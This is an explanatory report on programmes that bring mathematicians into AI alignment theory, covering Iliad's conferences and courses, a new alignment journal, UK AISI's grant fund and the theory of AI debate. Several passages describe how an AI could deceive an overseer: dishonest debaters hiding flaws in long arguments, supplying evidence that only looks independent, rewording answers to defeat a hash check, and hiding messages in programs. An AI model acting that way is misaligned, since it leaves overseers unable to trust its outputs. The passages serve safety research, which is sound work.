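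The merger also changes who gets a chance to enter the field. In 2023 Timaeus planned to spend part of its time introducing scientists to alignment. AISI's alignment team had also concentrated on building the field, but Irving now describes the new plan as "pivoting more to the machines". Resolution will hire experienced researchers and does not currently plan to train people who need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers, partly by drawing away senior people who might have founded other groups. They say they will support organisations that train beginners and may give them some of their own funding.

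Most readers who commented on Resolution's announcement were favourable. One asked for research on what a powerful AI system should be aligned to, but the hiring policy drew little criticism except from the founders themselves. There is a strong case against the policy, however. Hoogland was new to the field when he joined MATS, and two of the ten people who wrote the first papers were doctoral students. Under its present policy, Resolution would probably not have hired Hoogland at that stage, and it depends on other programmes to develop people like him.

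Whether this is a mistake depends largely on how soon superintelligence arrives. Irving thinks it will most likely arrive within two or three years, and few beginners could become senior theorists by then. He also says it could take ten years, and hopes it will. In that case, a student who starts now and finds someone willing to train them could be leading a research group well before then.

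## Iliad's conferences, taught course and fellowship

Resolution leaves training beginners to other organisations. Iliad, which calls itself an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, took on a large share of that work in 2026. Iliad and the PIBBSS fellowship are both projects of PrincInt. Iliad runs an annual conference, a month-long course and a mentored fellowship, and is helping to set up a journal. It also hopes to help start research groups similar to Timaeus and Simplex.

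### Three conferences

About 120 people attended the first conference, ILIAD, at the Lighthaven venue in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024. Tickets were free, and applicants outnumbered places. The announcement listed five tracks: computational mechanics, led by Riechers; singular learning theory, led by Hoogland; agent foundations, led by Daniel Herrmann, the philosopher and former PIBBSS fellow; agents' incentives, led by Tom Everitt, who with Richens proved the theorem about reconstructing an agent's causal model; and how these topics fit together, led by Wentworth.

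The rest of the programme was an unconference, in which participants propose and run their own sessions. The organisers hoped this would "release the latent creative energies in everyone attending". They kept the tracks partly for people who found so much freedom frightening.

The unconference format is also practical for a scattered field because the organisers don't have to choose the talks. To choose well, they would need to know which work matters, and hardly anyone can judge all of alignment theory, where most groups have no more than ten people and use different mathematics. At an unconference, a learning theorist with a half-finished problem can announce it in the morning and spend the afternoon with the four people who might help. Newcomers probably benefit less, because someone who doesn't know the open problems can't easily propose a session and may not know which sessions to attend.

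More than 100 people attended the second conference, ODYSSEY, from 25 to 29 August 2025. The topics now included debate and other forms of scalable oversight. The conference's home page, copied in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, listed Critch, Murfet, Jacob Hilton of ARC and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University among the attendees.

Some participants used ODYSSEY to collect open problems from the whole field. ARC and the researchers who work on causal incentives sent questions. Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, asked a mailing list on mathematically guaranteed safety for more. Quinn Dougherty replied that such lists were hard to write for that area because much of the work was basic engineering. He then suggested that specialists in programming languages try to define a certificate that a program contains no hidden message. Two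 programs can compute the same thing in different ways, so whoever writes the program can hide a message in the choice between them. Dougherty had notes towards a definition but no convincing example of a hidden message that it would catch. A mathematician looking for a problem would learn from this exchange how far the question is from being well posed.

Iliad planned a larger third conference, for 150 to 200 people, from 3 to 7 August 2026. It kept the unconference format and free tickets.

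### Nine papers and the first paid reviews

The organisers also wanted participants to leave with something they could publish. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describe the first attempt, which produced nine workshop papers. It took more than eight months, which they call "silly". They had asked each author to review two other submissions but assigned these at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They had worried most about getting too few submissions, but they received enough and were satisfied with the quality.

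Reviewers for ODYSSEY were offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing a "reviewer abstract", which tells potential readers what a paper contributes and where it is weak, according to the Alignment Journal's *An Alignment Journal*. The expected cost was about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply once the conference was over.

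One accepted paper gives an idea of the mathematics. It asks when a very wide neural network with random weights behaves like a random function, so that its outputs on different inputs are almost independent. Each layer applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to numbers that are approximately Gaussian. Suppose two inputs give uncorrelated numbers u and v, each with mean 0 and variance 1. After the next layer, their correlation is

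(mean of σ(u))² ÷ (mean of σ(u)²).

For the S-shaped function tanh, the mean is zero by symmetry, so the correlation stays at zero. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has mean 1/√(2π) and mean square 1/2, so the correlation becomes 1/π, or about 0.32. Unrelated inputs therefore produce related outputs after a single layer. The paper shows that the outputs are nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and has mean zero.

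This matters for a conjecture from ARC. ARC conjectures, roughly, that if a network has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random one, the property has a short structural explanation. To test this, researchers need networks that behave randomly by default. The anonymous reviewer called the result useful, but a fairly straightforward extension of known theory.

Herrmann wrote the reviewer abstract for a paper by Demski on when an updateless agent would choose not to modify itself. He warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic", and he thought the definitions were the main contribution. A mathematician from outside the field would struggle to find such advice in a forum thread.

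### From a residency to a course

Iliad's first training programme with PIBBSS was a six-week research residency, in London or online, with applications due in November 2025. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, an AI-written listing on an effective altruism site, describes it as open to doctoral students, postdocs and people with equivalent experience. Participants would receive $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority, and work with a mentor on a research proposal. The organisers would then help them look for philanthropic funding.

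Iliad's residency lasted six weeks, which is a short time to both learn the field and decide what to work on. In early 2026 Iliad replaced it with two programmes. The Iliad Intensive teaches the field in about a month, and the Iliad Fellowship supports about three months of mentored research. People who do very well on the course may continue to the fellowship. The fellowship is aimed at people at the level of doctoral students or graduates in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but applicants don't need the degree.

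| Programme | Dates | Place | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| April Intensive | April 2026, four weeks | London | $5,000 |
| Summer Fellowship | June–August | London | No figure |
| June Intensive | 6 June – 3 July | London | $5,000 |
| August Intensive | 10–28 August | Berkeley | $5,000 |
| September Intensive | 7 September – 2 October | London | $5,000 |
| Autumn Fellowship | 7 September – 4 December | London | $6,000 a month |
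| October Intensive | 5–30 October | Berkeley | $5,000 |
| October Fellowship | 11 weeks from 5 October | London or San Francisco Bay Area | "Fully funded" |
| November Intensive | 2–27 November | London | $5,000 |
| November Fellowship | 2 November – 5 February 2027 | London or San Francisco Bay Area | "Fully funded" |
| December Fellowship | 1 December – 5 March 2027 | London or San Francisco Bay Area | "Fully funded" |

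### What the Intensive teaches

Students on the Intensive work from 10 am to 6 pm, five days a week. Excluding lunch and an afternoon break, they spend about six and a half hours a day learning, which Iliad considers close to the most that people can manage. In April the organisers were still experimenting with how to fill the day. They found that students liked exercises, coding and variety. The Intensive most resembles ARENA, a course for engineers who want to work on alignment, but has more mathematics and less programming.

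Iliad planned 20 one-day modules in five clusters. The version that Iliad published in May has 19 taught modules and a section on prerequisites.

| Cluster | Taught modules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | How companies train models to behave; when comparisons made by people reveal the right goal |
| Learning | 5 | Singular learning theory; which training examples cause which behaviour |
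| Abstractions, representations and interpretability | 4 | Computational mechanics; natural abstractions |
| Agency | 4 | Reinforcement learning; Löb's theorem and logical induction |
| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | Debate; hidden messages and backdoors |

These subjects cover nearly every line of alignment theory, and the pace is very fast. One day on agent foundations covers decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. In 2015, MIRI ran separate three-day introductory workshops on each of these. A student can't master them in a day but may learn which one to pursue. Neither those workshops nor Kosoy's stream at MATS was designed to help with that choice.

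The module on debate shows what theoretical computer scientists can contribute. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps, too many for a person to check. One system states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. The other says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and a person can check that step. Students then prove exactly which problems such a procedure can settle in principle. They also study the weakness that Irving's experiments with human debaters revealed.

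### An exercise from the course

For the day on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, students chose between a programming exercise and a problem sheet. Those who chose the problem sheet proved the Bellman equations, which describe how good each possible situation is for the agent, and found a formula that solves them.

Consider an agent with a fixed rule for choosing its actions. In state s it receives the reward r(s), then moves to state s′ with probability P(s, s′). Each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The value V(s) is the expected sum of all these discounted rewards, starting from s. That sum is the first reward plus the discounted value of the state the agent reaches next, so

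V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′).

There is one such equation for each state. In matrix form they become V = r + γPV, and with I for the identity matrix the solution is

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

This requires the inverse to exist. If it did not, some nonzero vector x would satisfy x = γPx. Let M be the largest absolute value among the entries of x. Every entry of Px is a weighted average of entries of x, so none is larger than M in absolute value. Therefore M ≤ γM, which is impossible because γ is less than 1 and M is positive.

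For example, suppose there are two states with rewards 1 and 0, and from either state the agent moves to each with probability 1/2. If γ = 0.9, the values are 5.5 and 4.5. They differ by 1 because the expected later rewards are the same in both states.

If the agent can choose its actions, the equation includes a maximum over those choices, and inverting a matrix no longer solves it. But a similar argument about the largest entry still works. We can start with any guess for the values, put it into the right-hand side and use the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to less than 1 percent of its original size.

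An undergraduate who knows linear algebra could do this exercise, which is much easier than the problems Kosoy set her applicants. It is standard material with nothing specific to alignment, since it takes the reward as given. The module on reward learning introduces the question of where the reward should come from.

### The April cohort

About 40 people applied for the April round and 16 took part, or about 40 percent, compared with roughly 15 percent in MATS's winter round of 2023–24 and 17 percent in PIBBSS's first year. Iliad looks mainly for mathematical expertise, then for research experience, general competence and motivation, but the April standard was not very high. When one person asked whether university courses in calculus and probability, plus some self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, would be enough, Iliad answered that they probably would have been in April, but that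 later rounds might be harder to get into.

By its autumn announcement, Iliad was selecting for "estimated mathematical strength". Iliad did not announce the size of any later cohort, though it had said that cohorts might grow to 30. Six Intensives of 16 people would make 96 places in 2026, more than the highest estimate in Arb Research's 2025 count of people working on alignment theory. Even if most participants were well suited to the work, the existing groups could not hire them.

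The April allowances came to $80,000, not including meals, office space and teaching. About 20 people, more than the number of students, contributed to the materials, but Iliad and others can reuse what they wrote. Someone connected with a fellowship at Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, put the document on its reading list and commented that people "really liked it".

Iliad's organisers had the impression that most participants liked the course and would recommend it. They also acknowledged that the teaching was not always as good as they wanted and that some participants were unconvinced by the choice of topics.

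A reader raised a more specific problem with the module on agent foundations. The module begins with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can therefore be led through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off. The text concludes that any agent which reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The reader had written a post against this argument and was surprised that the post's point was neither accepted nor cited in the module.

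The usual counterexample is an agent that cannot compare some outcomes. It prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function fits, because B would need the same number as both A+ and A. Such an agent might swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up worse off than it started. But it can avoid this by never accepting anything it ranks below an outcome it has already given up. Someone who replied to the reader accepted the objection but argued that many real tasks have a complete ranking of outcomes, for instance when more profit is always better. The question matters for safety because some researchers hope that agents with incomplete preferences would not resist being switched off. If a course presents the stronger claim as settled, a mathematician could spend months building on it.

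### The fellowship and its extra cohorts

The first Iliad Fellowship ran from June to August 2026 in collaboration with PrincInt. The autumn fellowship began on 7 September, and fellows can attend lectures from the Intensive in the same London office. Iliad did not mention any research results from the first fellowship in its announcements of the later rounds, but this is not evidence of failure, because three months is a short time to prove a theorem.

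Iliad (2026) then added cohorts starting in October, November and December. It explained that powerful AI may arrive soon, so people who enter alignment earlier will have more time to contribute, and that it had enough good applicants to fill more places. All four fellowships will be running at once in the first days of December.

Irving gave the first reason as grounds for hiring experienced researchers, but Iliad adopted the opposite policy because of it. Even if Irving's short estimate is right, a strong mathematician who finishes a fellowship in March 2027 might have time to contribute to a well-defined project, though probably not to develop an independent agenda.

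The second reason concerns demand, which isn't evidence that the programme works. Applications for the October round closed on 31 August, as the first fellowship was ending, so Iliad had little chance to see what its fellows would go on to do before opening the round. More fellows also need more mentors, who were scarce at MATS. The larger programme may work if Iliad can find people who, like Kosoy in 2025, have time to teach but no money for stipends.

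The known outcomes so far are that one cohort of 16 finished the course, the course materials are public, and the first conference led to nine papers. Most of the cohort liked the course. Nobody can say before 2028 how many participants have become long-term researchers.

### A journal that universities might recognise

MATS fellows named a thin publication record as an obstacle more often than any other, and it is an even bigger problem for mathematicians who want a university post. Traditional journals are slow, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences favour work that improves performance over work that improves understanding. Workshop papers, including Iliad's own, usually don't count as formal publications. A forum post may get excellent comments within hours, but a hiring committee is unlikely to count it.

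The two sides also distrust each other. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel report that some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and reinvent existing work, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow, timid and too attached to credentials. Both writers see substantial truth in many of these complaints.

In early 2026, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), the managing editors of a new journal, described their plans in *An Alignment Journal*. The journal would publish theoretical and conceptual research and combine the speed of a forum with formal peer review. Iliad provides operational support, and the design includes ideas tried in its conference proceedings, such as paid reviews and reviewer abstracts. The editors expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, much more than ODYSSEY had. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page, and another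 $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. Reviewing a 20-page paper in three weeks would therefore earn $600. They considered about $3,000 per paper reasonable, because a typical paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

A paper in the Alignment Journal must make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The journal's examples include theorems, impossibility results and precise conceptual arguments. The journal also aims to publish more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. This could particularly help fellows, whose best result after three months may be a clear account of why an approach fails.

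Several of the journal's features are meant to satisfy universities. The journal plans to give each paper a permanent identifier and to have its own serial number. Papers will be archival, so authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or at a conference. Academics who have never heard of LessWrong may recognise some of the journal's advisers and editors. The advisers include Christiano, Irving and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. The eight senior editors include Kosoy, Murfet and professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London.

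One reader of the journal's first announcement thought phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "the core bet" made it seem addressed to people already in the alignment community. The editors said this was how they tend to talk, and promised to be more conventional. Another reader wanted room for speculative philosophy. Riedel replied that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal in a mathematical field, though he saw no point in excluding the work that matters. The trade-off is real because many of the hardest questions in alignment don't have agreed definitions yet.

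The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is funding the journal's first year, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The target for first submissions was April 2026 at the earliest. The journal has since begun inviting selected papers and plans to open submissions to everyone in October.

Universities will decide whether publishing in the journal counts, and they usually take years to trust a new one. Until then, the archival rule will be hardest on young mathematicians, who would be giving a good paper to a journal their next employer may not know. Tenured professors can take that risk more easily, and if enough of them do, the journal may become worthwhile for young mathematicians too.

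## Grants and workshops for academics who keep their posts

Senior academics seldom came back after one MIRI workshop, and few professors would give up tenure for a three-month fellowship. With a research grant, they can keep their jobs, and the money pays for time, computing and junior researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched such a fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. A mathematics institute in Sydney and the British research funder ARIA have tried related schemes.

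### Questions for each discipline

*The Alignment Project*, a notice on the UK government's grants website, invited "researchers across many fields who may have never considered this topic before". AISI was betting that such people already have useful tools and will apply them once somebody states the problem in terms they know. PIBBSS had found that its fellows made the most consistent progress where their own vocabulary already fitted the questions. AISI's staff tried to translate the problem into researchers' own terms before anyone applied.

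UK AISI's research agenda is a set of questions for separate disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. *Our priority research areas* advises readers to go straight to their own field. Each entry describes a problem, explains why it matters for safety, lists smaller problems and recommends a few papers. For example, UK AISI asks questions that an economist who studies information would recognise: what it would be best for an AI system to reveal about itself, how stable the resulting equilibria are, and whether different rules would improve disclosure.

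The Alignment Project covers areas that its team thinks the AI safety community underrates. It warns that some fields have much longer entries because the team's researchers and collaborators had worked on them, not because they matter more. Debate between AI systems gets the most attention, so some of the most detailed questions are for complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require.

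### What two debaters can prove to a judge

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person judges which of two AI systems gave the most true and useful information. Debate is a zero-sum game, and the systems learn by playing it against each other many times.

A judge is efficient if the number of steps they need grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. An efficient judge who listens to a single debater can settle the problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. For instance, finding a school timetable without clashes may be very hard, but checking one is easy. With two debaters who both play optimally, an efficient judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited by some fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. Most complexity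 theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved that the two differ.

The proof uses statements of the form

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that ... φ(x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ),

where each x is 0 or 1 and φ is a formula that is easy to evaluate. Any problem in PSPACE can efficiently be turned into a question about whether one of these statements is true. The debater who claims that it is true chooses the values after "there is", and the opponent chooses the values after "for every". The judge puts the chosen values into φ and evaluates it once. If the statement is true, the first debater can win whatever the opponent does. If it is false, the opponent can.

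If x and y can each take two values, the statement "there is an x such that, for every y, x and y differ" is false, because the opponent can copy whatever value the first debater gave x. With the order reversed, "for every y there is an x such that x and y differ" is true, because the first debater now chooses second and can pick the other value. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations of values, and the judge still has to check only one.

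Debate with an efficient judge can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who should win by trying the possible exchanges one at a time and reusing the same memory.

The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the debaters are optimal. Choosing a winning value for x₁ can be as hard as solving the whole problem, so we can't infer from the theorem how two AI systems with limited computing power would behave. Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed part of this in 2023 with "doubly-efficient" debate, in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation. Their work left unsolved a problem from Irving's experiments with people, in which dishonest debaters had won by using long arguments with hidden flaws.

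### An open question for complexity theorists

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with these arguments. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

Suppose a dishonest prover presents an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each step a probability of 99.9 percent. Multiplying these gives the whole argument a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw, and the prover, which can't locate the flaw either, can't reliably improve on 99.9 percent for any particular step.

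The estimator can assign the same probabilities to an honest prover's argument. If all 1,000 steps are correct but each gets 99.9 percent, the conclusion again gets 37 percent, and the prover can barely raise that figure by showing that one step deserves 100 percent. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only arguments in which small errors in the steps' probabilities hardly change the conclusion's probability, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability.

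Independent evidence can make a conclusion less sensitive to small errors in the estimated reliability of each piece. If each of 11 independent pieces of evidence has a 90 percent chance of being correct, the majority will be correct 99.97 percent of the time. If the true figure for each piece is 89 percent, the majority will still be correct 99.95 percent of the time.

The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm, which is useless for large problems. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, the part of its agenda for this field, UK AISI says it thinks exponential time is probably necessary and asks for a proof or a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions under which polynomial time would be enough.

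This supports AISI's premise quite well, because a complexity theorist could work on the question without having any opinion about AI. Some other problems on the list look similar. One is to find a class of functions in which a defender can efficiently protect a system against hidden triggers, but which nobody can efficiently learn from examples. Another is to prove a version of ARC's conjecture about coincidences.

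Other questions need more judgement. If the 11 pieces of evidence all come from one source, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is correct only 90 percent of the time. An AI system could make a judge overconfident by supplying evidence that only looks independent. Human judges add to the problem because they tend to share biases. AISI asks how anyone could tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent, and which definition of independence the theorems need. It expects the answer to depend on the subject, so a theorist would need to know something about how engineers or scientists collect evidence.

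A similar difficulty arises when a task has many acceptable answers and an AI system picks one that serves a hidden purpose. One idea is to accept only answers that a hash function, which turns any text into a number that is hard to predict, maps to a particular value. But the system could keep rewording its preferred answer until it got the right number. If the rule fixed ten binary digits of that number, this would take about 1,000 attempts. Someone first has to work out which features of an answer the restriction should apply to, and this is not yet a problem in complexity theory.

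A neat theorem can also rest on a poor model. The existing proofs assume that everyone knows in advance which parts of an argument are unstable, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. A specialist who works only from the written question might prove a better bound for that model and never learn that the assumption needed replacing. This is a reason to give newcomers a collaborator as well as a problem. Simon Marshall of AISI's alignment team works on debate and has a doctorate in quantum computing, according to Marshall's website. A complexity theorist could therefore discuss such assumptions with someone of similar training.

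### The first round

The fund began with more than £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon's cloud computing business also offered up to £5 million in computing credits. The fund was large for the field. The news site Transformer estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

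Applicants had six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September, to submit an expression of interest, which was little time for anyone who had never considered the subject. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks preparing a full proposal with a "research sponsor". AISI pays the grants monthly in arrears and ties payment to milestones. This suits experiments better than theorems, because a mathematician can't promise to prove a conjecture by a set date.

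More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026 (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). At most 7.5 percent of applications succeeded, a lower rate than in any of the fellowships with published figures. The awards went to eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then, new backers had raised total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

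Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Both February announcements describe the £27 million as available for research, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described it as already awarded. If the 60 projects received all of it, the average was £450,000 per project.

The February announcement lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the projects' fields, but doesn't give the number of theorists or newcomers. It describes three projects. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four more, which the Canadian research organisation CIFAR is funding as part of the Alignment Project. These four may or may not count towards the 60. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Tübingen, announced another. The last column of the table is a rough judgement based on these descriptions.

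| Recipients | Project | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Rules and incentives for AI systems | Theory |
| Jin | Guarantees for groups of AI agents, from game theory | Theory |
| Kong | When corrective training can be trusted, from statistics | Theory |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | A training method with more predictable results | Theory and experiment |
| Kahn | Simulated physics data for testing theories of learning | Theory and experiment |
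| Jiang | Estimating the probability of very rare failures | Applied statistics |
| LawZero | An AI system designed to be safe and not to act as an agent | Mostly building and testing |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Whether models notice that they are being tested | Experiment |

Three of these eight projects are mainly theoretical, and two more combine theory with experiments. We can't infer the share among all 60 from this, because funders choose which projects to describe. Newcomers are even harder to identify. The fund did reach people from outside computer science, since Bergemann and Morris are economists and Silverstein and Kahn are physicists. But someone with a long career in physics may also have spent several years on neural networks, and so may not be a newcomer.

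At least one pair of recipients has started publishing on the subject. *What transactive energy already knows*, a 2026 blog post on economics, discusses a working paper by Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Morris on how to govern an agent whose abilities and objectives nobody can fully observe. According to the post, the paper spread widely on social media. The paper is close in subject to the funded project, although the economists may have begun it before the grant.

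### The London conference

AISI also held an invitation-only conference in central London from 29 to 31 October 2025. Irving (2025) wrote in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that a core aim was to bring more specialists in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory into safety work, including people who had never done any. "Learning dynamics" included the algebraic geometry behind Timaeus's work.

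He posted this notice in an online chat for users of Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. These users could help by checking theorems about safety or verifying the software that safety depends on. Anyone interested could write to AISI, which offered some help with travel and chose participants by how well they fitted the programme.

The first reply was "Curious. Why complexity theory?" Irving answered with a link to the agenda, which explains why, but only to someone willing to read several pages about a subject they had not planned to study. The exchange shows that people comfortable with formal proof don't necessarily see what complexity theory has to do with AI safety.

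The conference opened seven weeks after the deadline for first applications and two weeks after the deadline for full proposals. People already on the shortlist could meet possible collaborators there, but a theorist who first became interested at the conference would have had to wait for the next round.

### Why the next round did not open

In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer, and UK AISI still expected this in March, according to its website. By August it had said, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other grants to academics.

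Money may be part of the explanation. If the first round used up the £27 million, as the same notice implies, another round would need new funding. AISI also had fewer people to run one after Irving, who gave family reasons for leaving in *Reflections on AISI*, and two members of its alignment team left to found Resolution. Every shortlisted applicant had worked with AISI's staff for a month, so losing senior researchers would have made a second round harder to run. This is a guess from the timing, and AISI may have changed its priorities instead.

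Universities work on long timetables, so a professor who had planned to apply in the summer might have arranged their teaching around the grant or promised a postdoc a job. The published agenda is still useful to that professor, but they now need another funder.

### Six weeks in Sydney

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute tried a six-week visit, which is less disruptive to participants' careers. Its programme on the mathematics of AI safety ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Murfet and Susan Wei, who had both worked on singular learning theory in Melbourne, organised it with the mathematician Geordie Williamson. They explain in the institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject". A main aim was to find guiding questions with the help of experts, whereas AISI had written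 its questions before inviting anyone.

Kosoy gave seven of the 30 listed sessions, on subjects from sequence prediction to why alignment needs mathematical and philosophical rigour. Earlier that year she had been unable to fund her own mentorship, but now an established institute gave her a lecture series. Marcus Hutter spoke about ideal agents, Chris Olah of Anthropic about how neural networks work internally, and Shafi Goldwasser about using interactive proofs to check the output of language models. Goldwasser is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

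Edmund Lau, by then at AISI, took questions about the field, including the fund's call for learning theory. He also gave a talk that shows how a familiar subject can provide the entry point the organisers wanted. Information theorists often choose between models by description length, the number of bits needed to write down the model and then the data with the model's help. A good model shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the model itself.

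How many digits does a model's parameter setting need? It only has to be precise enough to predict well. With n examples, that means picking out a region near the solution whose volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. This takes about

λ log₂ n

binary digits. With 1,000 examples, a solution with λ = 5 needs about 50 digits and one with λ = 4 about 40. Lau's result is that a code exists in which λ controls the length of the parameter in this way, even for singular models such as neural networks. An information theorist can start from this without first learning how to resolve singularities.

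Another talk dealt with whether training behaves like Bayesian learning, a gap Murfet had acknowledged. Ronan Hitchcock said that measuring λ with random nudges works surprisingly well on very large networks, for poorly understood reasons. He studied how long a random walk made of such nudges takes to leave the region around a solution, a question probabilists have asked about many other systems.

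Over six weeks, visitors can ask basic questions and come back with better ones, which is hard to do at a three-day conference. One session was called "Making sense of alignment agendas". But most of the speakers already worked on AI or its theory, and a list of talks can't show how many other mathematicians came or whether any of them changed what they work on.

### ARIA's smaller grants

ARIA helped fund the Alignment Project and made 15 small grants through its own scheme, Mathematics for Safe AI. It also runs a larger programme, Safeguarded AI. At the Alignment Project's launch, Ammann, who had moved to ARIA from PIBBSS, said she hoped to work with AISI on "mathematically rigorous understanding and assurances" for advanced AI.

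ARIA started from one kind of solution, mathematical proof. A proof about an AI system's behaviour needs a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a precise definition of harm. Specialists in logic, probability and programming languages can see at once where they might help. Theorists who doubt that anyone can write down such a model for a hospital or a power grid will find less to do, and AISI's wider list may suit them better.

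Small grants suit a field where nobody knows which ideas will work, because a funder can try 15 ideas for the price of a few large projects. A professor can also accept a small grant without reorganizing a department. But these grants seldom pay for a team over several years, so a promising result quickly needs a second funder.

### Whether grantees stay

None of the Alignment Project's recipients can reach the two-year mark before 2028, and some of the grants will have ended by then. The four Canadian projects have $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. The ELLIS Institute's grant supports five full-time researchers for two years.

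A professor with a permanent job may stop working on alignment when a grant ends, because they still have a salary and can quietly return to economics or physics. A MATS fellow whose funding ends has to find a post, and may look for one in alignment. The grant may have more effect on the professor's students and postdocs. Someone who writes a doctoral thesis on debate has a reason to continue even if their supervisor moves on, provided that a university or research group will hire them.

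Academics are also good at describing their existing work in the terms a new fund uses. A theorist who studies interactive proofs could write about AI oversight in the introduction and prove the same theorem they would have proved without the grant. Such a grant would increase the number of people counted as working in the field but add very little alignment research.

Grants and workshops depend less on retention than a fellowship does. If someone proves that prover-estimator debate needs exponential time, everyone working on debate can use the result, even if the person who proved it never works on alignment again. But a single paper is unlikely to settle less well-defined questions, such as what counts as independent evidence. Researchers would have to propose a definition, see it fail and try again, so they would need to stay in the field.

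A headcount would overstate the fund's success. If the leaders of all 60 projects each gave alignment a tenth of their time, they would add the equivalent of six full-time researchers, not counting anyone they hired. AISI would learn more by following both the 60 successful applicants and the 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out, since both groups were interested enough to spend a month on a full proposal with AISI's help.

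## Theorists hired directly or on leave from universities

Since 2022, AI companies and nonprofits have hired established theorists, either outright or for a semester or a year, on the assumption that experienced researchers need a good question more than a course. A professor on leave can spend most of the working week on alignment, while one with a grant may spend only a tenth of it.

### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

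Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, works on quantum computing and complexity theory. Readers of his blog asked what it would take for him to work on alignment. He treated this as an amusing hypothetical and replied that money mattered less to him than having a technical question he had some chance of answering. He then talked with Jan Leike of OpenAI, and in 2022 he agreed to spend a year there. Leike had attended MIRI's workshops in 2013 and 2015, so those workshops contributed indirectly to Aaronson's hiring, though he would not appear on a list of their participants.

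Aaronson kept 30 percent of his time for his students and his quantum computing centre in Austin, and planned to go back to quantum computing afterwards. Daniel Filan introduced him on AXRP (2023) as a visiting scientist working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety.

OpenAI's alignment team was most interested in debate. It wanted to know whether famous theorems of complexity theory could show how a weak but trustworthy judge might force a powerful, untrustworthy AI system to tell the truth. One of these theorems, IP = PSPACE, says that an efficient judge who can toss coins and question a single all-powerful prover can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Aaronson saw an obvious difficulty, which was that the theorem applies to statements already written in mathematical form, and nobody has written "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" in that form. He suggested that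 doing so might be 90 percent of the problem. After leaving OpenAI he still hoped to do something exciting with debate, which suggests that his work on the question he was recruited for had not yet produced a result that satisfied him.

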